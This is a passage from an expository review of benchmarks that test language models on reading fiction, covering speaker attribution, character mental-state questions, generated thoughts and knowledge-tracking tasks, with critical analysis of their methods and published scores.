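Michel and colleagues call this joint scoring because the encoder processes a stretch of text once and the system then attributes all the quotations in it. Earlier encoder systems processed the surrounding text again for every quotation, which is wasteful in a long conversation. Joint scoring takes 0.43 seconds per novel on average. The same encoder takes 10.8 seconds when it handles quotations one at a time, and Llama-3-8b, a large language model from Meta, takes between 400 and 2,800 seconds. This is the basis for the claim that joint scoring is over 1,000 times faster than methods based on large language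 models, although the 0.43 seconds do not include the time BookNLP takes.

| Method | Named tag | Pronoun or description | No tag | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint scoring | 99.3% | 95.5% | 89.3% | 94.5% |
| Same encoder, one quotation at a time | 98.9% | 91.6% | 86.9% | 92.6% |
| Llama-3-8b | 94.9% | 93.1% | 81.8% | 89.8% |
| BookNLP+ (2024) | 98.6% | 70.2% | 66.4% | 78.5% |

BookNLP+, an improved version of BookNLP, uses an older encoder and looks at only 200 tokens. All of these systems were given the corpus's list of characters, which nobody would have for a new book. The scores also leave out rarely mentioned characters, for whom joint scoring reached 92.3%. Michel and colleagues ran a more realistic test, without a character list, on the openings of about 90 other books. The system scored 77.5 out of 100 for grouping lines by the same speaker, compared with 68.1 for standard BookNLP.

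### Does it take mind-reading?

Understanding "said Emma" doesn't require a theory of mind, and "she said" usually requires only keeping track of who "she" is. Over 60% of the quotations in the corpus have some kind of tag. A system that read every tag correctly, but did no better than the 2017 rules on everything else, would score nearly 80%. The overall score of 94.5% is therefore weak evidence of theory of mind, and the 89.3% for untagged lines matters more.

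A reader could use theory of mind to work out who speaks an untagged line. In one such reply in *Pride and Prejudice*, the speaker complains that his wife forced him to visit a new neighbour last year by promising that the man would marry one of their daughters. Someone who knows Mr. Bennet will recognize his weary sarcasm and his opinion of his wife's schemes. But a reader could also name him correctly from the order of the conversation, because Mrs. Bennet has just told him to call on Mr. Bingley and the person spoken to usually answers.

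In 2023, Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained a small network to identify speakers in novels without the text of the dialogue. Its only input was a sequence of characters: the five most recently mentioned before a quotation, the one mentioned just after it and, optionally, any mentioned inside it. In novels it had not been trained on, the network identified the right speaker for 57% of quotations without a named tag, compared with 53% for a version of BookNLP+ that used the actual words. The 57% includes lines tagged with pronouns, where the next character mentioned is often the "she" of "she said", so the network probably did worse on lines with no tag. Still, it had no information about what the characters were talking about or what they believed.

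The results for joint scoring also suggest that most of the useful information is close to the quotation. With a window of 500 tokens, around a page of a novel, accuracy on untagged lines was 86.9%, and expanding the window to 2,000 tokens added 2.4 points. Readers of the television scripts in TVShowGuess, by contrast, needed earlier scenes for about half of the characters or more. Pronouns made a larger difference than window size. When Michel and colleagues let the system choose only among names, with a window of 1,000 tokens, accuracy on untagged lines fell from 88.2% to 76.7%.

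Their explanation of why joint scoring works also concerns reference. Before training on novels, the encoder could already link two distant mentions of the same character. Training on one quotation at a time weakened this ability, while joint training preserved more of it.

The encoder's training data may have included these famous novels, which could have helped it with a short window. But a small system can find nearly every speaker in at least some novels it wasn't trained on. Michel and colleagues labelled *Dark Corners*, a novel published after Llama 3's training data ended. On lines without a named tag, Llama-3-8b got 98.4% right and BookNLP+ 98.3%. The book was evidently easy, since BookNLP+ got only 69% of such lines right in the 22 classics.

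Michel, Epure and colleagues (2024), however, argue in *Improving Quotation Attribution with Fictional Character Embeddings* that people also rely on a mental picture of each character, which they revise as they read. To imitate this, they gave BookNLP a numerical summary of how each character talks, based on the lines whose tags name the speaker. This improved its accuracy on the other lines in the 28-novel version of the corpus. But style alone was a poor guide. When they matched single quotations from the same novels to characters only by similarity of style, the best score was 58.9, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect.

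GraphLit's summaries, which draw on the passages in which a character appears, helped more. On the larger version of the corpus, without *Howards End*, they raised accuracy by up to 11 points for lines tagged with a pronoun or description and 4 points for untagged lines. The reason may simply be that the summaries show whether a character is a "he" or a "she". If they had helped mainly by revealing what characters think and want, one would expect the larger gain on the untagged lines. Joint scoring also does better on untagged lines without any such summaries, at 89.3% against GraphLit's 80.4%, although it uses a much longer stretch of text and was tested on a different set of novels.

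None of this rules out mind-reading in the hardest cases. Suppose Emma, her brother and their father are discussing a letter that someone has opened, and one of them says, "I never touched it." Turn-taking doesn't help with three people, so the reader has to ask who feels accused. Separate scores for two-person and group conversations would be a better test, but Michel and colleagues do not report them. Not all of the remaining errors (10.7%) are failures of mind-reading, either. For about 2% of all quotations, BookNLP had not found any mention of the true speaker in the 2,000 tokens, so the system had no correct option.

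### PersonaEval

PersonaEval, which Zhou and colleagues built to test whether models can judge role-play, removes most of these clues. It has no narration, and therefore no tags, and its dialogues have only two turns, so a model can't identify a speaker by looking at who spoke two lines earlier.

The benchmark's three tracks are the Chinese screenplays, dialogues from 771 English novels, and transcripts of a video series by *Wired* magazine in which an expert explains a subject to a child, a teenager, a college student, a graduate student and another expert. For the videos, the model has to pick the correct level from these five. Over 90% of the items come from the novels, so the overall score is practically the score for novels.

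| Track | Items | Chance level | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novels | 26,208 | 25% | 41.3% | 69.5% | 93.0% (45 items) |
| Screenplays | 1,658 | 25% | 28.3% | 60.3% | 60.0% (3 items) |
| Videos | 699 | 20% | 56.7% | 62.1% | 87.5% (2 items) |
| All | 28,565 | about 25% | 40.9% | 68.8% | 90.8% (50 items) |

Gemini had the best overall score of the nineteen models and versions tested. The human averages for each track can be calculated from the published results of the twenty participants. People did no better than Gemini on the screenplays, but this is very weak evidence because there were only three items and some participants may have relied on translation software. The gap on the novels is more convincing, even though DeepSeek-R1 had failed all of those items.

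Three text-similarity programs each supplied one distractor for the novels and screenplays. But the description most similar to Huckleberry Finn's may be another description of Huckleberry Finn. In one published item, the candidates are Huck Finn, Huckleberry Finn, Tom Sawyer and Uncle Tom, who is from a different novel. Huck has just spoken, so only Tom Sawyer makes sense, but DeepSeek-V3 gave each version of Huck a probability of 50%.

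In another item, from *A Storm of Swords*, the speaker doubts that his father would forgive him for killing a relative and a king. The researchers explain why the speaker must be Tyrion Lannister, but the answer printed as correct is his father, Tywin, who appears a second time as "Lord Tywin Lannister". If the benchmark contains the same mistake, a model that understood the scene would be marked wrong. It is unclear how many items have such problems.

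Zhou and colleagues think that people succeed because they infer what a speaker intends, while models rely too heavily on style. Their examples only partly support this. In an exchange from *The Adventures of Tom Sawyer*, Huck suggests running away, and the other speaker replies that an innocent man will hang if they say nothing. The researchers identify this speaker as Tom from his conscience and courage. But Huck's line contains the words "leave town, Tom", so the 2017 rule about forms of address would have been enough to identify him. GPT-4o gave Huck 60% and Tom 30%.

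A Harry Potter item that Gemini got wrong is similar. Harry wonders why Ron doesn't understand him, and someone replies that Harry is getting obsessed with Malfoy. Gemini chose Hermione because the reply sounded measured. The researchers say the answer is unambiguously Ron, since Harry is thinking about Ron and the reply addresses Harry. Their argument rests on who is mentioned and who is addressed, which makes Ron likely, but Hermione could have joined in. The item also prints the hidden speaker's thoughts in brackets, so the model does not have to infer them.

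The researchers chose these few examples themselves, and other items may well require more insight into the characters. But the examples show that a model can fail to identify a speaker because it misses a simple language cue, just as it can succeed by using one, so a low score is no better a measure of theory of mind than a high one.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that models are not yet "human enough" to judge role-play, because a judge that confuses the speakers may praise or blame the wrong one. This is a reasonable warning for the models of 2025, but a judge normally knows which character it is rating. It has to decide whether a reply suits Hermione, not whether Hermione or Ron said it. Real role-play conversations also run to more than two turns, as the researchers acknowledge.

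They see more promise in reasoning models than in extra training on role-play. QwQ-32B, which was trained to reason through reinforcement learning, scored 54.0%, against 37.7% for Qwen2.5-32B, an ordinary model of the same size. Five worked examples also raised DeepSeek-V3's score on the novels from 43.3% to 54.1%, so some of its mistakes, such as naming the person who has just spoken as the one who replies, may have come from unfamiliarity with the task.

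## Asking what a character believes, intends, feels or wants

A novel doesn't come with a list of its characters' motives, so anyone who writes a question such as "Why does Vautrin fill the other men's glasses first?" also has to decide on the right answer, and needs some reason to trust it. The CharToM-QA benchmark takes its answers from comments that ordinary readers left in e-books. LitCharToM relies on GPT-4o's reading of each scene. ROLETHINK uses characters' thoughts, either taken from the novels themselves or reconstructed from study guides.

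### From a reader's note to a question

To build CharToM-QA, Zhou and colleagues started with reading apps in which people underline passages and comment on them. They took novels from Project Gutenberg, found Chinese translations, and kept the twenty books with the most notes. Readers' interest therefore shaped the benchmark, in which *Madame Bovary* accounts for 167 of the 1,035 questions and *The Red and the Black* for 15.

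The questions are about four kinds of mental state. A belief is anything a character takes to be true, whether fact or opinion. An intention is a plan, or the motive behind what someone is doing now. Emotions are strong feelings, and desires are needs or longings. These categories overlap, since people usually intend to do something because they want something.

One published item comes from Balzac's *Father Goriot*. Vautrin, a lodger in a Paris boarding house, calls for a bottle at dinner. He fills the glasses of his neighbours Eugène and Goriot, pours himself a few drops, and sips while they drink. Then he makes a face and cries that the wine is corked. An item like this takes seven steps to make:

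1. A language model discards notes that do not say what a character believes, intends, feels or wants. "I can't stand Vautrin" would go, because it only describes the reader's feelings.
2. An annotator marks the words in the note that describe the mental state, taking them literally and adding no inference of their own. Zhou and colleagues call these words the "key note". They do not print the one for this scene, but it was probably something like "buttering them up so the business doesn't fall through".
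3. GPT-4o rewrites the key note as a full sentence, which an annotator checks. Here the sentence is that Vautrin deliberately flatters Eugène and Goriot so that his "business" will not fall through. This becomes the reference answer.
4. GPT-4o reads the passage and writes several questions that this sentence would answer.
5. GPT-4o then checks whether each question and the answer fit together, this time without the passage. When it could see the passage, it approved too many questions about trivial details. At most four questions survive.
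6. An annotator picks the best one and may edit it. In this case it is why Vautrin chose to fill Eugène's and Goriot's glasses first.
7. For the multiple-choice version, GPT-4o writes three distractors, sometimes using mistakes that models made when they answered in their own words. The distractors here are that Vautrin wants to impress the whole table with his generosity, to assert his superiority, or to test how the two men react to the wine before involving them in secret plans.

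So the answer comes first, and the question is written to fit it. The four annotators had expertise in literature and had to pass a trial before starting. GPT-4o supplied most of the wording, but the interpretation came from a human reader who had commented on the scene. This is an advantage over asking a model to invent both the question and the answer.

It also means the answer can be no more accurate than the reader's understanding at that moment. In the novel, Vautrin has arranged for a young man to die in a duel, and he drugs the wine so that Eugène will be asleep instead of warning the family. He barely touches his own glass because of the drug. The reference answer is right that he is protecting his "business", but flattery has little to do with it. None of the four options mentions a drug, so someone who had finished the book would have to pick the least bad one.

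### Marking written answers

Each question also has a version in which the model writes its own answer, in one sentence. Comparing its words with those of the reference answer would be a poor way to mark it, since "butters them up" and "flatters them" have hardly a word in common. Zhou and colleagues instead imitated a teacher marking an exam. GPT-4o first splits each reference answer into its essential points, called bonus points. It then reads the model's answer, decides which of these points it contains, and looks for factual or logical errors, called defects. This gives two measures:

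Bonus point coverage = bonus points contained in the answers ÷ all bonus points

Penalty rate = answers with at least one defect ÷ all answers

Suppose that a girl named Nora has broken her grandfather's watch and hidden it inside the piano. He thinks he left it on the train. A model answers three questions about them:

| Question | Bonus points | Model's answer | Points covered | Defect? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
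| Why won't Nora play the piano? | She fears he will find the watch; she wants time to get it repaired | She is afraid he will find the watch | 1 of 2 | No |
| What does her grandfather believe? | He left the watch on the train | He left it on the train, and a porter stole it | 1 of 1 | Yes |
| How does Nora feel when he blames himself? | Guilty; relieved that he suspects nothing | Angry with him | 0 of 2 | Yes |

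The answers contain two of the five bonus points, so coverage is 40%. Two of the three answers have a defect, so the penalty rate is 67%. Both measures are necessary because an answer can contain everything the marker was looking for and still get something wrong, as the second does. The penalty rate does not reflect how serious a mistake is, so the invented porter counts as much as the wrong emotion.

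A model could raise its coverage by listing as many motives as possible, so Zhou and colleagues limited answers to one and a half times the length of the reference answer. Some models ran over the limit and had their answers cut off, which may have lowered their scores for reasons unrelated to the characters.

For the question about Vautrin, GPT-4o wrote that the gesture might show friendliness and generosity and make Eugène less distant, while hiding Vautrin's true intentions. When GPT-4o marked this answer, it gave one of the two bonus points, presumably the one for trying to please the men. It also recorded a defect, because nothing in the excerpt suggested that Vautrin wanted to make Eugène less distant. In the multiple-choice version, GPT-4o wrongly chose the option about testing the men's reactions.

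GPT-4o did better on an item from *The Count of Monte Cristo* about what the Count believes Villefort thinks of him and what he expects Villefort to do. This is a second-order question, like the harder version of the Sally-Anne test. GPT-4o wrote that the Count expected Villefort to be suspicious and to investigate him, and its answer earned both points and no penalty.

### Results by mental state

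These are GPT-4o's scores in English when it saw about 2,000 tokens of the story:

| Mental state | Questions | Bonus point coverage | Penalty rate | Multiple choice (chance: 25%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | 201 | 44.4% | 51.7% | 54.7% |
| Intention | 220 | 34.6% | 60.0% | 51.4% |
| Emotion | 463 | 36.1% | 61.1% | 51.8% |
| Desire | 151 | 52.8% | 47.7% | 55.0% |

GPT-4o did best of the six models in the main comparison. The other five were GPT-3.5 and four small open models. The marker found defects in 70% to 87% of their answers, depending on the model and the kind of question, and they scored between 34% and 50% on the multiple-choice questions.

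In the table, GPT-4o scored highest on desire questions and lowest on intention questions, but part of that difference may come from the reference answers. About 63% of the desire questions have only one bonus point, against 48% of the intention questions, and a single point is easier to cover in one short sentence. In multiple choice, where the number of bonus points doesn't matter, GPT-4o's scores for the four kinds of question are within four points of each other. Some kinds have so few questions that a gap of that size could easily be chance.

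The effect of format is even clearer in the smaller models. In multiple choice, they did best on emotions (45% to 50%) and much worse on beliefs (34% to 42%), but their written answers usually had higher coverage for beliefs than for emotions. Perhaps a model can often rule out three unsuitable feelings without being able to name the right one. These scores do not support a general ranking of how hard each mental state is for models.

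When GPT-4o worked in Chinese, the language of the readers' notes, its penalty rate was about 15 to 22 points lower for every kind of question, and its coverage was 6 to 9 points higher. Its multiple-choice scores hardly changed. A model that understands a character in Chinese presumably also understands that character in English, so scores for written answers must partly depend on how closely their wording matches the answer key.

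Yang and colleagues report that a newer model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 set to high reasoning effort, answered 65% of the 201 belief questions correctly. GPT-4o had scored between 54.7% and 58.7%, depending on how much of the story it saw, so GPT-5.4 got 13 to 21 more questions right. This is a small improvement for models released about two years apart. Beliefs in novels may still be hard for models, or there may have been little room to improve. People who had read the novels scored only 62% on a mixed sample of the questions, and if many of the answers are as doubtful as the one about Vautrin, even a perfect reader would score well below 100%.

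### LitCharToM and EvolvTrip

*EvolvTrip* introduced a benchmark, LitCharToM, and a method for improving performance on it. LitCharToM has 2,539 multiple-choice questions about twenty works, including *The Hound of the Baskervilles*, *Siddhartha* and several of Shakespeare's plays. It covers the same four mental states as CharToM-QA, but its answers are not based on readers' notes. GPT-4o writes each question together with its right answer and distractors, then checks them. Human annotators rechecked a large share and judged 92% of those accurate.

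The material comes from CoSER, an existing collection of scenes from books that records what characters say, do and think. Some of the thoughts are already interpretations. In CoSER's version of the opening scene of *King Lear*, for example, Lear thinks, "I must know which daughter loves me most," a line that Shakespeare didn't write. GPT-4o receives these thoughts when it writes the questions.

EvolvTrip, the method, resembles ToMPro, which had GPT-4 keep notes on film characters, but its notes have a stricter form. Each one is a "triple" that consists of a character, a type of mental state and its content. One of the triples for the opening scene is:

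(King Lear, BelievesAboutCordelia, Cordelia's silence is a sign of defiance and disrespect)

GPT-4o goes through the story one part at a time. For each character, it looks at what they say, do and think, leaves out events they could not have observed, and writes triples for the rest. It also receives the character's earlier triples, so that it can merge similar ones and replace any that no longer hold. For instance, Lear's belief about Cordelia should change when he begins to see that he has misjudged her. Each triple includes the number of its part of the story. The triples form a graph whose points are characters and events and whose links are mental states, so a program can trace one character's mental states through the book.

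The models then answered the questions with and without the relevant triples in the prompt. The researchers tried this with only the current part of the story, and again with summaries of the earlier parts added. These are the average scores for six of the sixteen models:

| Model | Current part | With triples | Current part and earlier summaries | With triples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70.7% | 74.4% | 71.0% | 74.1% |
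| GPT-4o-mini | 69.5% | 73.4% | 71.1% | 74.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 64.5% | 64.4% | 64.6% | 65.3% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 63.6% | 63.5% | 64.1% | 65.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 60.2% | 63.2% | 64.4% | 64.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 58.0% | 63.5% | 54.5% | 56.4% |

The largest gain was 5.4 points, for Qwen3-14B. The researchers describe the improvement as consistent, but Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3.3-70B gained nothing when they were given only the current part. Some of the other figures look unreliable. Two different InternLM models have identical scores throughout the results with earlier summaries, and in the other set of results one of them gains exactly 2.00 points on all four mental states.

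A more basic problem is that the triples can give away the answer. One question is about Siddhartha's intention in his spiritual journey, and the right option is that he wants to understand Atman, the true self, "beyond words and rituals". One of the triples in the prompt lists his desire "to truly know Atman beyond words and rituals", so a model can find the right option by matching the words. Two small Qwen models got this question right only with the triples, which the researchers present as an example of the method bridging gaps in reasoning. The overlap is unsurprising because GPT-4o wrote both the triples and the questions, and it was instructed to start from relevant triples when writing the questions.

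A test on five of the books, with 779 questions, partly avoids this problem. The researchers trained three small models on other books to write their own triples before choosing an answer. These models scored between 58.1% and 58.7%, 2 to 4 points better than the same models trained without triples. GPT-4o's wording could not leak into the prompt, so the gain is better evidence that spelling out a character's mental states helps. But the models may have learned from the training examples how GPT-4o tends to phrase mental states, which would help them guess its answers.

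When the same small models were given GPT-4o's triples for these five books but no training, they gained at most one point, whereas Qwen3-8B had gained 4.7 points across all twenty books. The benefit evidently varies a good deal from book to book, so an average over twenty books is a poor guide to the gain on another book.

GPT-4o did much better on LitCharToM than on CharToM-QA, scoring around 71% without triples (the model is listed as GPT-4 in the results table but as GPT-4o in the text). Both benchmarks use four-option questions, mostly about old, famous books. GPT-4o probably had an advantage on questions whose answers it had written itself. The text that comes with the questions may also make them easier. The summary for the Siddhartha question includes nearly the right answer, that the teachings he grew up with no longer satisfy him and that he wants to understand the self better.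 The question about Vautrin in *Father Goriot* comes with no such help.

### Writing a character's thoughts

Xu, Wang and colleagues (*Guess What I am Thinking*, 2025) went further and had models write a character's thoughts. They think a chatbot that plays a fictional character would be more convincing if it worked out the character's thoughts before it spoke. Their benchmark, ROLETHINK, has 6,058 items from 76 books. The model receives a description of a character and the story up to a certain point, usually several thousand tokens, and writes the character's next thought.

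Each of the 4,189 items in the "gold set" uses a thought from a novel as the reference answer. GPT-4o searches each chapter for passages of inner monologue, and human reviewers keep only those that form a complete train of thought and lead to an action. A program then hides the thought. In an example from *A Game of Thrones*, Cersei asks Ned Stark whether he loves his children. The hidden thought is about what he would do if another child threatened their lives, and what his wife would do if the threat came from Jon.

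The 1,869 items of the "silver set" cover moments when the novel does not give the character's thoughts. Xu and colleagues collected analyses from the study-guide websites CliffsNotes and SuperSummary. GPT-4o picked out the motives in these analyses and located the point in the chapter where the character might have had them in mind. In one item, Tyrion Lannister stands in front of his father with a crossbow. The reference, which was not written by a novelist, is a monologue about his lost wife, his father's contempt and his need to be free. It is about three times as long as a typical thought in the gold set.

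The reviewers rejected about 63% of what the program had extracted. Even so, one of the two gold examples in the paper should not have passed, because the rules of the gold set exclude spoken words. The example describes Stannis Baratheon brooding over how to take the throne when his rivals have more gold and men. In the book, he says these things aloud to his adviser Davos, and none of the five novels in the series has a chapter from Stannis's point of view.

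Xu and colleagues measured how many words and phrases a generated thought shared with the reference and whether one implied the other. They also had GPT-4o and five people rate each thought from 1 to 5. In the gold set, the score measures how close a thought comes to the author's, and a 4 or a 5 requires every element of the original. In the silver set, raters judge whether the thought suits the character's motives, knowledge and situation, and their instructions do not include the reference, so the score measures plausibility.

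Gemini 2.5 Pro, given only a character's name and a short introduction along with the scene, received average human ratings of 2.47 on the gold set and 3.62 on the silver set. With a method called MIRROR, its ratings rose to 3.17 and 4.40. MIRROR has three steps:

- The model recalls earlier events that bear on the scene, and a search program finds the relevant passages.
- The model predicts how others would react to what the character might do. If Jon Snow deserts the Night's Watch to join his brother Robb's rebellion, Robb may be encouraged, but his commander will be disappointed and the Watch will hunt him down.
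- The model discards whatever is irrelevant and writes the thought.

Xu and colleagues call the second step theory of mind. Leaving out this step lowered the gold score from 3.17 to 2.58, but leaving out the memories lowered it more, to 2.36. Similarly, in ToMPro's earlier results, GPT-4 identified speakers better when it had information about recent events.

Writing the thoughts first also helped models predict what characters would do. On LifeChoice, a separate set of multiple-choice questions about decisions in novels, Gemini scored 59.1% without thoughts, 62.9% with thoughts based on the short introduction, and 65.7% with MIRROR.

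Some of the published ratings are doubtful. In March 2025, Xu and colleagues released a first version of ROLETHINK with 616 items, all from the series *A Song of Ice and Fire*. The final version has nearly ten times as many items and 71 more books, but GPT-4o's scores are the same to the first decimal place, with a second decimal added. The final version also replaced Qwen2.5-72B with Qwen3-32B, yet all 30 of the new model's scores begin with the same digits as the old model's. This is very unlikely to happen by chance with new items and a new model. At least some of the figures probably come from the smaller benchmark, so it would be unwise to treat them as results for 76 books.

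### Choosing, explaining and imagining

A test could use the dinner in *Father Goriot* for all three kinds of task. The model could choose the reason for Vautrin's gesture from four options, explain the gesture in a sentence, or write what Vautrin is thinking as he pours.

Multiple-choice answers are the easiest to mark, but a model can find the right one by rejecting three bad options, and may never have thought of it on its own. *EvolvTrip* acknowledges that multiple choice tests only whether a model can recognise an answer. The options also limit what a good reader can show, since one who knows about the drugged wine can't say so unless an option mentions it.

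Questions that ask for an explanation give no answers to choose from. Happé asked her participants to explain why Helen praised the encyclopedias, and she could accept any suitable explanation because she had written stories that left little room for disagreement. A scene from Balzac leaves more room, yet the bonus points come from a single reader's comment. A model that answered "to put them to sleep" would earn at most one point, for protecting the business, and the marker might well record a defect.

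Writing the thought demands the most of a model, but a low score on this task is also the least informative. On the gold scale, a thought that takes a "completely different direction" from the original gets 1 out of 5, however well it fits the character. Cersei's question could have made Ned think of his dead sister or his old friend the king, and either would have suited him, but George R. R. Martin chose something else. Xu and colleagues did not have people write thoughts for the same scenes, so nobody knows how a devoted reader of the novels would score.

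The silver scale accepts thoughts that differ from the reference, but it may score smooth, reasonable ones too highly. Xu and colleagues also asked three literary experts to compare generated thoughts with the references, and the experts found the models' versions more logical but emotionally simpler. The models could express anger and fear, but were worse at divided loyalty and guilt that a character is trying to suppress. A monologue without such conflicts could still get full marks on the silver scale, which gives marks for clear reasoning and has no explicit criterion for emotion.

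## Testing what a character can know

In *Father Goriot*, Eugène drinks Vautrin's wine because he doesn't know that Vautrin has drugged it. A reader who does know has to set that knowledge aside to understand why he drinks. Readers of fiction do this constantly, since narrators tell them things that some characters have not seen or heard. Knowledge also looks like a good subject for a test, because readers can usually agree on whether Ned Stark was in the room when something happened, even if they may never agree on what he would think about.

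### Predicting what a character will do

In an example by Yang and colleagues, a man named Mark is in a hurry, and his dog, Rufus, has stopped beside an injured person in the brush. The reader has to decide whether Mark will look for Rufus or call 911.

The reader must notice that the fact about the injured person came from the narrator, then ask whether Mark could have learned it another way. The brush hides the scene from him, the story mentions no cry for help, and Rufus hasn't come back. Mark knows only that his dog is missing and time is short, so he will look for the dog. A model that skips these steps picks the phone call, because the story contains an emergency and a man who could help.

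This differs from the Sally-Anne test in two ways. Sally falsely believes the ball is where she left it, a place the story has already mentioned. Mark has no belief about the injured person at all, so a model can't succeed by going back to an earlier state of the world. Yang and colleagues also ask what Mark will do, not what he thinks. They argue that a question such as "What does Sally think?" cues the model to keep track of what characters know.

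The task, Knowledge-sensitive Next-action Prediction, uses 500 stories that people had posted on two websites, in five genres from romance to science fiction. A model condensed the stories. GPT-5 then looked in each one for a fact that a character could not know at some point but that would change what the character did. This could be another person's private thought, an event elsewhere or in the future, or a secret such as the location of a treasure. If GPT-5 found no such fact, it invented one and worked it into the story. It cut the story off just before the character acted and wrote two options for the next action, one for a character who lacks the fact and one for a character who has it.

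Three assistants checked the results and revised about 40% of the material for this task and its companion. They looked for options that were meant to be wrong but made sense for some other reason. Suppose a very shy boy is in love with a girl who, unknown to him, thinks he is weird. "He does not have the nerve to confess" would not work as a wrong option, because his shyness alone would explain it.

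The stories also never mention that the character is unaware of the fact. *SimpleToM* (2024), an earlier benchmark of short everyday stories, follows the same rule because a model could otherwise get the answer by matching the words "notices" and "does not notice".

### Spotting impossible knowledge

In the companion task, Implausible Knowledge Detection, the model reads a whole story of about 600 words and decides whether it contains a logical error. If it finds one, it must quote the sentences responsible. Half of the 1,000 stories contain no logical error. In the other half, GPT-5 has rewritten one event so that a character uses knowledge they could not have.

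One altered story is about Beatrice, a little girl who does chores for an old woman, Agatha, because she believes Agatha is a witch. In her mind, Beatrice calls the chores "secret witch training with the mysterious woman". When Beatrice gets lost in the forest, Agatha finds her and rings a bell for the searchers. The Duke arrives and says, "No more of your 'secret witch training' with the mysterious woman." He has no way of knowing her private phrase. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 all missed this. Their reasoning focused on whether Agatha, who turns out to be a real witch, contradicts herself by denying it.

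To score the location of an error, Yang and colleagues compare the model's quotation with the answer key word by word:

Overlap = words in both passages ÷ words in either passage

This measure is also called intersection over union. The sentence with the Duke's outburst has 23 words, and the outburst is 11 of them. If the key contains the whole sentence and a model quotes only the outburst, the overlap is 11 ÷ 23, or 0.48, although the model has found the error. On a story without an error, a model scores 1 if it reports no error and 0 otherwise. On an altered story, it scores the overlap if it reports an error and 0 if it doesn't.

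| | Next action (chance: 50%) | Sound stories accepted | Altered stories caught | Overall | Location, altered stories | Location, all stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 92% | 82% | 70% | 76% | 0.61 | 0.72 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 69% | 88% | 48% | 68% | 0.30 | 0.59 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 67% | 28% | 86% | 57% | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5.4 | 61% | 93% | 27% | 60% | 0.12 | 0.53 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (V3.2) | 57% | 94% | 27% | 61% | 0.16 | 0.55 |
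| GPT-4o | 49% | 92% | 10% | 51% | 0.03 | 0.48 |

The last column is misleading, because a model that called every story sound would score 0.50 there. GPT-4o scores close to 0.50 while locating almost no errors. Gemini 3 Pro was best at locating errors in altered stories, but it has the lowest score in the column because it also reported errors in most of the sound stories.

When readers reported an error in an altered story, the average overlap was about 0.87 for people, 0.63 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.44 for GPT-5.4. These figures are the location score for altered stories divided by the share caught. The models therefore probably flagged the wrong sentence in some of the stories where they appeared to catch the error.

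The human scores come from two people who answered 50 questions per task. The 23-point human lead in predicting the next action is large enough to show that people are better at it, but the 8-point lead over Claude Opus 4.5 in spotting errors is within the margin of error, which is about 12 points for a sample of 50.

Longer reasoning made almost no difference to the next-action scores. GPT-5 scored 57% at its lowest reasoning setting and 58% at its highest.

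### Telling the model what to look for

The standard instructions for both tasks don't mention what characters know. For the error task, they define a logic error only as an inconsistency with the logic of the plot. When Yang and colleagues told models to focus on what each character knows, accuracy rose by an average of 14.8 points on the next-action task and 12.6 points on the error task. GPT-5.4 gained the most. With this hint, the best next-action score was 85%, still below what people scored without it.

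They also made errors easier to locate in three steps, first highlighting the altered event, then also highlighting the passage that introduced the secret fact, and finally adding the hint about knowledge. Over these steps, GPT-5.4's score on altered stories rose from 0.12 to 0.22, 0.30 and 0.61, and Gemini 3 Pro's rose from 0.47 to 0.68, 0.73 and 0.80. People scored 0.86 with both passages highlighted and no hint.

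Highlighting alone more than doubled GPT-5.4's score and raised Llama 3.1-70B's from 0.08 to 0.39, though Yang and colleagues see no clear improvement from it. Finding the relevant passages was evidently part of the difficulty. Adding the hint then improved scores more than the highlighting had for seven of the fourteen models, including GPT-5.4, but less for Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5.

They conclude that models don't understand how people's actions depend on their knowledge. The results fit at least as well with the idea that models can work out what a character knows but often don't unless asked. In *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026) report that Llama 3.1-8B recognised characters' mental states 99.4% of the time on *SimpleToM* but predicted their behaviour correctly only 28.9% of the time, with two options to choose from.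 Reminding the model of the mental state raised its accuracy in predicting behaviour to 63.2%. Saxena and colleagues caution that such an improvement doesn't prove the model already had all the necessary knowledge.

### Problems with the next-action task

In every next-action item, the correct action is the one that doesn't depend on the secret fact. A model could get a perfect score by finding the fact that stands out and choosing the action that doesn't use it, without considering what the character could see. The hint to focus on characters' knowledge nearly reveals this shortcut. Yang and colleagues could have prevented it by including items in which the character does learn the fact. For example, if Mark had followed Rufus into the brush and seen the injured person, the correct action would be to call 911, but a model using the shortcut would answer that he goes after the dog.

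Under this design, a model that always let characters use the secret fact would score 0%, not 50%. GPT-4o's 49% could come from guessing, or GPT-4o may have worked out about half of the items and wrongly let characters use the secret fact in the rest.

A reader might also take "What will Mark do next?" as a question about the plot. Authors seldom mention a bleeding stranger and then let the hero go home, so an experienced reader expects Mark to find the stranger and call for help. Language models are trained on a great deal of fiction and have presumably learned the same expectation. A model that answers "call 911" may be predicting the plot rather than misjudging what Mark knows.

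The human scores count against this objection, since people received the same instructions and nearly always understood the question as intended. Yang and colleagues also removed the options and let models write their own answers, which GPT-5 then matched to the two actions. The scores hardly changed, so seeing the wrong option had not caused the models' errors. But this check can't rule out the plot reading, because a model that is continuing a story will use what the narrator has revealed with or without options.

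Some of the published items are doubtful for other reasons:

- **The fair.** A woman meets her returning boyfriend at a village fair, having already decided to leave him. The options are that "David" postpones a public proposal or goes ahead with it. The story mentions neither the name David nor any plan to propose.
- **The wedding.** A man attends the wedding of a woman he seems to have loved, and gives her a small box. She has secretly planned a dance with him after the toasts. According to the answer key, he slips away because he doesn't know about the dance. But a guest who has put on a tuxedo and promised to be there might well stay for the toasts anyway.
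- **The green button.** A narrator trapped in an alien control room can't read the symbols on a button, yet reports that they mean "Double-press Recall". All six models in the published example had the narrator press it. The key treats this as impossible knowledge, but the narrator must have learned the meaning at some point to be able to tell us. When a character tells their own story, what the narrator knows and what the character knows are hard to separate.

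### Plot holes in general

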